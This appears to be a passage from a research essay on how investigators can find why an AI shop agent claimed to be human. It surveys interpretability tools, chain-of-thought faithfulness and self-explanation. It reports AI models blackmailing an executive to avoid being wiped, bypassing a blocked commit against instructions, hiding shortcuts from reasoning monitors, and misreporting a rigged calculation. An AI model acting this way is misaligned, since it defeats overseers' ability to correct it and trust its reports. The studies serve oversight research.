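They checked this interpretation by steering the models along the axis. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When playing a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This is close to what Claudius did. Gemma, steered the same way, seldom claimed to be human and more often took on nonhuman characters. An investigator therefore can't tell from a low reading on the axis which character has replaced the Assistant.

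A human shopkeeper persona might not even produce a very low reading. When Lu and colleagues steered models with no assistant training towards the Assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The axis seems to have begun as a direction for helpful people and become associated with AI later. When Claudius politely offered to deliver an order while wearing a blazer, it could therefore have been nearer the Assistant end than a model playing a ghost would be.

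### Which conversations move a model along the axis

To follow drift turn by turn, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models being tested. They averaged the tested model's activations over each reply and measured where that average fell on the axis. The tested models stayed in the normal range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from the Assistant end when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing the nature of AI. All three tested models did this, whichever model played the user.

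Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the models near the Assistant end. The models moved away from it when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, asked what their experience was like, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Most of a shop agent's work resembles the safer requests for checklists and explanations, but an argument about whether the shopkeeper can wear clothes is closer to the messages that moved the models away.

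Lu and colleagues also tried to predict the readings from the meaning of the user's latest message alone. The message's meaning explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply's. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the previous position. That fits poorly with an account in which the effects of hundreds of earlier messages slowly add up. But users write in response to the conversation so far, so the latest message also carries information about earlier ones. A better test would put the same message after a short history and a long one and compare the readings.

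### From a correlation to a cause

Lu and colleagues first tested whether a model's position on the axis correlates with its behaviour, using Qwen and the other models. They created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played some role and answered a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

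The role prompt could explain this correlation even if the axis has no effect on the replies. An instruction to play a demon might shift the activations and separately cause harmful replies. The demon and the angel were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

To test whether the position itself had an effect, the researchers capped the activations. Whenever the reading fell below a minimum $\tau$, they moved the activation back along the axis until it reached that minimum:

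$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0).$$

Here $v$ has length one. If the minimum is 5 and the reading is 3, the formula adds 2 along the axis. If the reading is 6, it changes nothing. The cap applied at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. (They did not report capping results for Gemma.)

On 1,100 prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The capped and uncapped models received the same prompts, so the reading on the axis, or something later in the computation that depends on it, must have contributed to the harmful replies. The size of the effect is less certain, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum after trying many combinations on these same tests.

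They also replayed whole conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. Llama's reading fell slowly, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama recognised signs of serious distress and suggested that the user also seek contact with other people.

A cap would work the same way whatever had lowered the reading. If capping stopped Claudius from promising to deliver in person, the investigator would know that the shift along the axis mattered, but not whether the shift came from the quarrel, the home office in the system prompt or an old note. Lu and colleagues identify which kinds of message tend to move a model, but finding out why a particular conversation moved it at a particular point requires editing the context.

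The axis could reduce the number of runs needed to test those edits. An investigator could delete the objection about Sarah, run the edited context through the model once, and see whether the reading just before the next reply rises. Detecting the same effect from behaviour alone might take hundreds of sampled replies. If the reading changed, the investigator would still need to sample replies to confirm that the behaviour had changed too. The axis would also have to be found again for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is not one of the three models studied. None of those three was a frontier model or reasoned before replying.

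### Which features favoured a reply

A probe measures a property that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from many activations and describes each new activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (zero for most features), and $b$ is a constant. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature labelled "deliveries" might be active throughout a shop's history but have nothing to do with a promise to deliver in person, so an investigator needs a way to identify the features that mattered.

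Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe such a method, developed at OpenAI. They sample several replies to one prompt, some with the unwanted behaviour and some without. For each feature, they estimate how much less likely a reply would have been if the feature had been at its average level while the model read the prompt. Testing this directly would take a separate run for each feature, and their autoencoders typically have two million. A gradient gives an approximate answer for all of them at once:

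$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

In this formula, $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is how fast the reply's negative log probability changes with the activation. Suppose a feature is 3 units above average and each unit lowers the negative log probability by 0.2. Then $\delta$ is 0.6, so with the feature at its average level the reply would have been about $e^{-0.6}$, or 55%, as likely. Subtracting the score for a reply without the behaviour removes features that make any reply to that prompt more likely.

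Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of good and bad replies to pick the 100 highest-scoring features, then steered with each one to see whether it changed the behaviour. More of these features changed it than did the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. The same feature ranked first for both this model and a second one, which sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. Boosting that feature in a model without the problem increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The boost also made the writing aggressive and extreme, and they named the feature "provocative".

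This approach suits an episode like Claudius's because it needs only one model and one saved context that sometimes leads to the behaviour. It works less well when the behaviour is almost certain, because a small change to any one feature then hardly affects the reply's probability. The gradient is close to zero, so even an important feature can get a low score. A restart point that produces both normal and strange replies would work better.

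### Descriptions in words

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about activations. Researchers train them on questions with known answers, such as what the system prompt contained, but an investigator then has to trust their answers to other kinds of questions.

Natural-language autoencoders do not need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The reconstructions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

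A description can help with reconstruction and still be false in its details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool's description included a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more often true when they were about general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check these statements against the text, but nobody has a comparable reference for checking statements about what a model believes.

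The best example of a useful reading comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions of its internal activity kept mentioning Russian long before the reply, even before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This made them suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with replies still in the original language. The tool had helped to trace the behaviour to training, which context edits can't do. However, a good guess might have been enough. Karvonen and colleagues found that two older Claude models could usually guess the causes of four odd behaviours, including this one, from a description of the behaviour.

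The timing of internal activity can also help to separate explanations. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the mismatch. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. In Claudius's case, it would help to know whether the activations suggested a human shopkeeper before the first human-sounding message or only once the model began writing it.

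The descriptions may also show whether a replay seems artificial to the model. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such descriptions suggest that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. If the descriptions mentioned testing much more often in a replay than in the original episode, the simulated customers would need to be more realistic.

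### Do the tools improve on reading the transcript?

Karvonen and colleagues tested three of the tools using thousands of prompt edits whose effects had been measured in their CHIVE pipeline. A predictor model read a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points, then gave the probability that the claim was true. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points for the true claims and by at most 15 for the false ones.

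One version of the predictor saw only the transcript. The others could also use a tool up to five times to read the studied model's activations. None could edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The table shows the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. A score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

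| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The conclusion was the same with more tool calls, other prompts and a different model under study.

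The interpretability tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma-3-27B had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named a channel. It filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had answered correctly without the descriptions.

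The natural-language autoencoder's outputs usually described both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the outputs explicitly stated the link for three (0.6%). Applying the autoencoder to every token of the transcript raised this to only 1.2%.

The same kinds of tool have done better at finding quirks that researchers deliberately trained into a model. According to Anthropic, an auditor with a natural-language autoencoder uncovered a hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. A trained quirk can show up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. In CHIVE's cases, the causes were already in the prompt, where the predictor could read them directly. If something in Claudius's context triggered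 the episode, it is more like CHIVE's cases than the trained quirks.

Developers also use such tools for system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their result may not carry over to that use. Most of CHIVE's behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. In a system card, developers may examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool its grader, and this may have clearer representations. System cards also often concern what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour, and developers can concentrate on unusually specific readings.

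But a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about what caused its behavior. For example, learning that a model saw a way around its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if it would have respected those permissions had it thought the workaround illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive and testing them with an intervention where possible. Their results don't count against capping or steering, which change a model's internal activity, because the predictors could only read it.

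### A short signal in a long context

CHIVE's prompts were short, and a tool that works on a short text may fail on a long one. Google DeepMind ran into this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes on short texts, then tested them on prompts that buried a harmful request in large amounts of code. The harmless prompts in the long-context test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes differed mainly in how they combined the scores of individual tokens:

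| How the probe combines scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Best run of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores fails on long requests because the many low scores outweigh the few high ones. Suppose a request has 100 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. If the request has 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1 and the probe raises an alarm. If it has 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe doesn't. Using only the highest scores avoids this problem, but every added token is another chance of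 a high score by accident. Using the highest-scoring run of ten tokens is a compromise between the two methods. Training on long prompts also worked, but the training cost 22 times as much.

The right way to combine scores depends on what the investigator is looking for. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens suits a search for a harmful request, which takes up a few lines, but it could miss a change of character, which may show up faintly in every sentence of a reply. Averaging over one reply at a time, as Lu and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise.

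As a context grows, activations may also change for reasons unrelated to any odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compares the active features in English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences shared more features than the first, which suggests that the model builds up a fuller representation of meaning as it reads. The result is preliminary, but it is a reason to compare Claudius's activations on 31 March with those from an uneventful day when its context was about as full. Investigators who used its first message for comparison could mistake normal development for drift.

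A long context also has too many activations to read each one closely. A natural-language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer of a 30,000-token context would produce 9 million tokens of text, some of it false. With five calls of up to 32 positions each, CHIVE's predictors could have inspected at most 160 positions, or about 0.5% of such a context. A probe takes little compute and can cover every token, but at a rate of one false alarm per thousand tokens, it would raise about 30 false alarms. It is better to use replays to find the step where the risk rises, then read the activations closely there.

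### Tracing one output through the model

An attribution graph comes closest to showing how a model arrived at an output. Researchers replace parts of the model with features they can label, then trace backwards from one output token to estimate how strongly each feature influenced later features and the output. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas activated, followed by features for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

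According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding an attribution graph takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and the graph captures only a fraction of the model's computation. *ADAG*, a system published in April 2026, reduces this work by having a language model describe the groups of features in the graph. Its tests still used short questions, such as asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city.

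The early graphs also took attention as given, so they could show that information had passed from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first. In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found it. A similar graph for Claudius might show that "home office" had influenced a message, but not why the model attended to those words instead of "digital agent".

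Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. Writing the activations of the two tokens behind an attention score as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs,

$$s\approx\sum_{i,j} f_i\,f'_j\,\bigl(d_i^{\top}W d_j\bigr),$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are the strengths of the features at the two tokens and $W$ is a table of weights belonging to the attention head. (The full sum also has a constant part and an error.) For "Sally", a feature for the names of aunts and uncles was important. When the researchers removed its influence on the scores of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

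The pairs explain a token's score, but its share of attention also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores too, but they had to look through them by hand to find what had drawn attention away from a token. A context of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs of positions for each head, far too many to search by hand. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to narrow the search by starting from the output and following only the attention that contributed to it. But *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in an image generator, still treats attention as fixed and leaves explaining why the model attends where it does to future work.

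## Reading the model's reasoning and asking it to explain itself

Tools that read activations need access to the model's weights, but anyone with the saved text can read what the model wrote. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is in the context when the model acts, so it may influence the action. An investigator can also ask a model afterwards why it did something, but that explanation is written too late to have influenced the action.

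### Why investigators start with the reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is a quick way to find hypotheses. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a frontier model often stated in its reasoning that it intended to subvert the task. GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended) when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. If Claudius had reasoned about its home office on the night of 31 March, an investigator would know at once which line of the system prompt to edit first.

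Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. It can be unfaithful by leaving out something that affected the answer, or by including a reason that had no effect. Neither failure is visible in the text, so an investigator has to test the reasons as well as read them.

### Testing a stated reason

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a wish to survive leads models to blackmail. In its scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that the executive is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

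The researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. They cut each chain just before a given sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and looked at the continuations in which the next sentence meant something different. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence $S$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{outcome}\mid S\text{ absent})\;\|\;p(\text{outcome}\mid S\text{ present})\,\bigr],$$

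where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same.

On this measure, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. But a model that skips a point often makes it a few sentences later, so removing it once doesn't remove its influence. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the point stayed out of the rest of the chain. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them changed the outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about two to four percentage points if blackmail and its absence had been equally likely. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had a larger effect.

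Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are mostly rationalisations, but they don't treat the result as definitive, because a motive could affect the model without appearing in its reasoning. Resampling the reasoning also leaves the prompt unchanged, and their prompt includes the same instruction about pursuing goals that Hopman and colleagues found to be a major trigger of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1. The models differ, but the two results are compatible, because the prompt may push a model towards blackmail whether or not the model writes that its survival matters.

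Inserting a sentence by hand is quicker than resampling, but it can give the wrong answer. Macar and colleagues added sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns to a model's reasoning. Sentences that were handwritten or borrowed from other chains of thought barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An investigator who wrote "But I have no body" into an agent's reasoning and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the thought was irrelevant.

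### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

To study influences that the reasoning does not mention, Macar and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each they picked a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of that chain, and had it finish the reasoning.

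The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. The rate usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused most of the increase. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, was also 30% less common in reasoning written with the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The model does work through the question, but the hint biases many small choices, so a reader who looks for one dishonest step may not find any. A home office mentioned in a system prompt could influence an agent's reasoning in the same way without the agent ever mentioning it.

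Karvonen and colleagues found similar problems in reasoning about ordinary requests. When they ran CHIVE on reasoning models, they identified many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure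 on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful, but not mentioning a shortcut had become weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in half of its solutions and never mentions one in the other half. When it doesn't mention a shortcut in its reasoning, the chance that it took one anyway is about 10% with the first figure and 27% with the second. An outside investigator usually won't know whether a model's training included such a penalty.

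Some models can also control their reasoning to a considerable degree. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that the benchmark did not exist when the model came out.

### When the choice becomes fixed

Even when a model writes a reason before it acts, it may have settled on the action before writing the reason. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in a simple game on a nine-by-nine grid. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced the model to choose a direction, and recorded the probability of each direction.

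They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred direction no longer changed. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of these decisions, the model explicitly stated its choice in the text, and in all but one of those the preference had settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. An investigator who looks for the cause just before the model states its choice may therefore be looking hundreds of tokens too late.

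The choice became fixed gradually. The preferred direction changed six times on average before commitment, and the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. Commitment can only be identified in hindsight, because it depends on the preference not changing later.

The reasoning also affected the model's choice of direction. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the second-choice direction was correct, the model always switched to it if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. These handwritten assertions had a much larger effect than the sentences added in the blackmail experiment, probably because they stated a conclusion and the model had to choose immediately.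 The sentences in the blackmail experiment only raised a consideration, which the models could dismiss as they continued reasoning.

The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings at various points in the reasoning. The model's preferred direction changed 682 times, but whether its answers were correct changed in only 14 of those cases. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. So a model can describe its situation accurately in a way that explains little of what it did. However, the game is much simpler than running a shop, and nobody has made these measurements on an agent weeks into a deployment.

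### Asking the model afterwards

Claudius explained its claims to be human by citing a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Anthropic could check this explanation because a meeting involves other people. If Claudius had said instead that the quarrel about Sarah had confused it, that would have been harder to disprove.

When someone asks a model why it did something, the model predicts a suitable answer from its context, much as an outsider would after reading the same transcript. Within the same session it may have slightly more information, because attention gives it access to activations computed at earlier tokens. But some causes of its behaviour are not in the context. For example, part of the true explanation may be chance in sampling, but the model has no record of the random draws and will probably give a reason anyway.

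Asking the question also changes the context. "Why did you pretend to be human?" implies that the model was pretending, and a cooperative model may accept that. In a live deployment, the answer stays in the context and can affect what the agent does next. It is better to run the model on copies of the saved context and ask many times, in different words. On some copies, the model should also be asked about something the agent did not do. If it explains that just as confidently, there is little reason to trust its other explanations. Even consistent answers are weak evidence, since several outsiders reading the same transcript might also agree on the wrong cause.

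In a long deployment, compaction may also have removed the relevant messages. If someone had asked Claudius in mid-April about the episode, it might have had none of the original messages in its context. It could still have looked up its notes, which described the invented meeting.

### How much access models have to their own states

A model's account of itself would be better evidence if the model could observe its own activations. Conversation alone can't show whether it does, because a true report and an invented one may read the same. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that address this problem by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking the model about it.

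To get a vector for "all caps", for example, the researchers recorded the model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. They told the model that they might inject a "thought", added the vector in only some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude models sometimes said they did and named the concept. In the clearest cases, the models reported an injection before the concept had affected their output in a way that could have revealed it, so they must have detected it internally.

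The models succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, according to VentureBeat, and they often added details that the researchers could not verify. The task was also easier than explaining to an investigator what caused a behaviour, because the researchers had told the model what to look for and it had to report only that a concept was present.

A later experiment, described in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to asking a model about its past. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier part of a Qwen-32B model's context, then asked about them. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, but its activations contained clear signs that it had detected the injections. These signs faded in the last layers before the output. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the share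 of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%.

The model's answer therefore depended heavily on what it had just read about AI, and its denial was poor evidence that it had detected nothing. Even with the document, it identified the concepts only roughly. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, out of the about 3.2 bits needed to name the right one every time.

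### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Training might make self-reports more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on more than 36,000 yes-or-no questions each. After each of its own replies, the model had to say, for example, whether it would still have made the same mistake if the parameters had had other names. The measured effect of the change determined the right answer.

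The researchers then tested the models on a task that was not part of the training. Each model had given an answer that agreed with a hint in the prompt, and it had to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. In one version, users asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question came with a cue such as a professor's answer. The table shows how often each model said that the hint had mattered when it really had, followed by how often it said so when it had not. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, is there for comparison:

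| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, cue | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always attributed its answer to the hint and the large one hardly ever did, so neither model's explanations were very useful. Both improved with training, although the large model still missed most of the cases where a hint had changed its answer. Opus probably had an advantage on the cues, because the cues that made no difference more often pointed to the correct answer. The improvement also carried over to new CHIVE investigations, including some with prompts from a different source, where both models did about as well as Opus.

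A yes-or-no answer is only useful to someone who already has a cause in mind. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, but the results were weaker and mixed. The large model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, while the small model did not improve. On new investigations, the researchers gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong, which misled strong predictors and could mislead an investigator too.

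A model may also get better at predicting its own behaviour just by learning from the training examples how it tends to behave, so better predictions don't show that it is observing itself. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Another group found such an advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of judging hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more data to appear across behaviour as varied as they tested.

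Self-explanation training also changes the model, which is a drawback when investigating a past episode because the version that gives the explanation is not quite the version that acted. In a preliminary test, Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty that kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged and made its predictions neither better nor worse. But if a different model can learn to predict the behaviour equally well, an investigator could train that one instead and leave the original unchanged.

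## Judging whether the cause has been found

Investigators can have replay rates, edited contexts, activation readings and the model's own account, and still disagree about why the model acted as it did. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so investigators can't check an explanation directly and can only test the predictions that follow from it.

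### Tests for an explanation

If a quarrel made an agent claim to be human, replaying the saved context should reproduce the claim at a measurable rate, and removing the quarrel should lower that rate. The quarrel explanation should also predict what happens in untested contexts. At least one rival explanation should predict something different there, because a result that every explanation predicts doesn't help to choose between them. Finally, a fix based on the explanation should work.

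In one case from Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE pipeline, a prediction about the cause succeeded. A model converting a user's code to MATLAB had replaced the user's data with a sine wave. If the cause was a general tendency to plot sine waves in MATLAB, rather than something odd in that user's code, sine waves should also appear in responses to unrelated MATLAB requests. They did, and they never appeared when the language was R or JavaScript.

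*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a harder case. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker to a software library and commit the change, but the library's many existing type errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model got around the block, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. In its reasoning, it often mentioned how much work the fixes would be. It used fewer workarounds when the library had fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task.

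The researchers also tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose the scope of a review of its work, expecting that if it knew, it would prefer a narrow review that would miss the workaround. Kimi showed no such preference. But it may have known and still not preferred the narrow review, because it recognised the test, misunderstood the options, or was willing to cheat but not to hide it. The researchers therefore advise changing your mind very little after a failed prediction, unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked if the hypothesis were true.

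That advice is sensible but risky, because almost any hypothesis will survive if successes count fully and failures hardly count. A positive control reduces this problem. The researchers could instruct a model to hide its workaround and check that it then chooses the narrow review. If it does, a negative result from Kimi is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. Independence is difficult to achieve, since three experiments that use the same unconvincing simulated customers may agree only because they share that flaw.

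It helps to be explicit about how far an investigation has got:

| Finding | Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible story | The explanation fits the known events | Choosing what to test |
| Reproduced behaviour | Replays show the behaviour more often than ordinary contexts do | Looking for the cause in the saved context |
| Demonstrated trigger | Removing one thing lowers the rate, and comparison edits do not | Saying that this thing mattered in this context |
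| General explanation | Predictions hold in new contexts where rival explanations fail, and a fix based on it works | Forecasting behaviour elsewhere |

### Candidate causes of the Claudius episode

Nobody has published a replay of the Claudius episode, so every account of what triggered it is still plausible but unconfirmed. Other evidence supports the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, but that theory does not identify a trigger.

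Claudius made claims that required a human body only after an Andon Labs employee had corrected the story about Sarah. This order fits the idea that one invention led to the rest. Anthropic writes that Claudius seemed to "snap into a mode of roleplaying as a real human" only after the claim about Evergreen Terrace. Other models also tend to continue their own mistakes. But a model that was already playing a human could have invented Sarah too, and the idea doesn't explain why Claudius invented her.

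An investigator could test this by restarting from just before the message about Sarah, giving Claudius a different false claim to defend, such as having sent an email that it never sent, and having the employee object in the same way. If Claudius was trying to stay consistent, it should invent more emails. If it was already playing a human, it should still mention visits and clothes. The investigator would need the exact contexts from before the message about Sarah and after the correction.

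**The misleading setup.** Anthropic reports that Claudius discovered that its instructions described Slack as email. The false description had been there for weeks, so it can't by itself explain when the episode happened. The discovery could explain the timing if it came shortly before the episode, but Anthropic doesn't give its date. One edit should remove the discovery and keep the false description, and another should correct the description from the start. Making these edits requires the full system prompt, of which Anthropic has published only an excerpt, and every message in which Claudius commented on the discrepancy.

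Anthropic states that no part of the episode was an April Fool's joke. In an online discussion of the report, one reader objected that the visible record can't establish this, because the model could have noticed the date, acted strangely and later stopped without writing anything about it. The reader found this much more plausible than an unrelated breakdown that happened to fall on 1 April and then ended inexplicably.

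The reader is right that a reaction to the date can't be ruled out just because the record doesn't mention one. The coincidence is only moderate evidence for it, though. An episode that touched two dates in a month of trading would include 1 April about one time in 15 by chance, and people notice such coincidences after the fact. The date may also have helped end the episode without having started it.

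The date could have been the original trigger even though Claudius invented Sarah on the afternoon of 31 March, which seems too early. In UTC, the standard time that many computer systems use, 1 April began at 5 p.m. San Francisco time. If the scaffold showed Claudius UTC timestamps, the new date could have appeared in its context before the evening. The model could also have reacted to 1 April being the next day.

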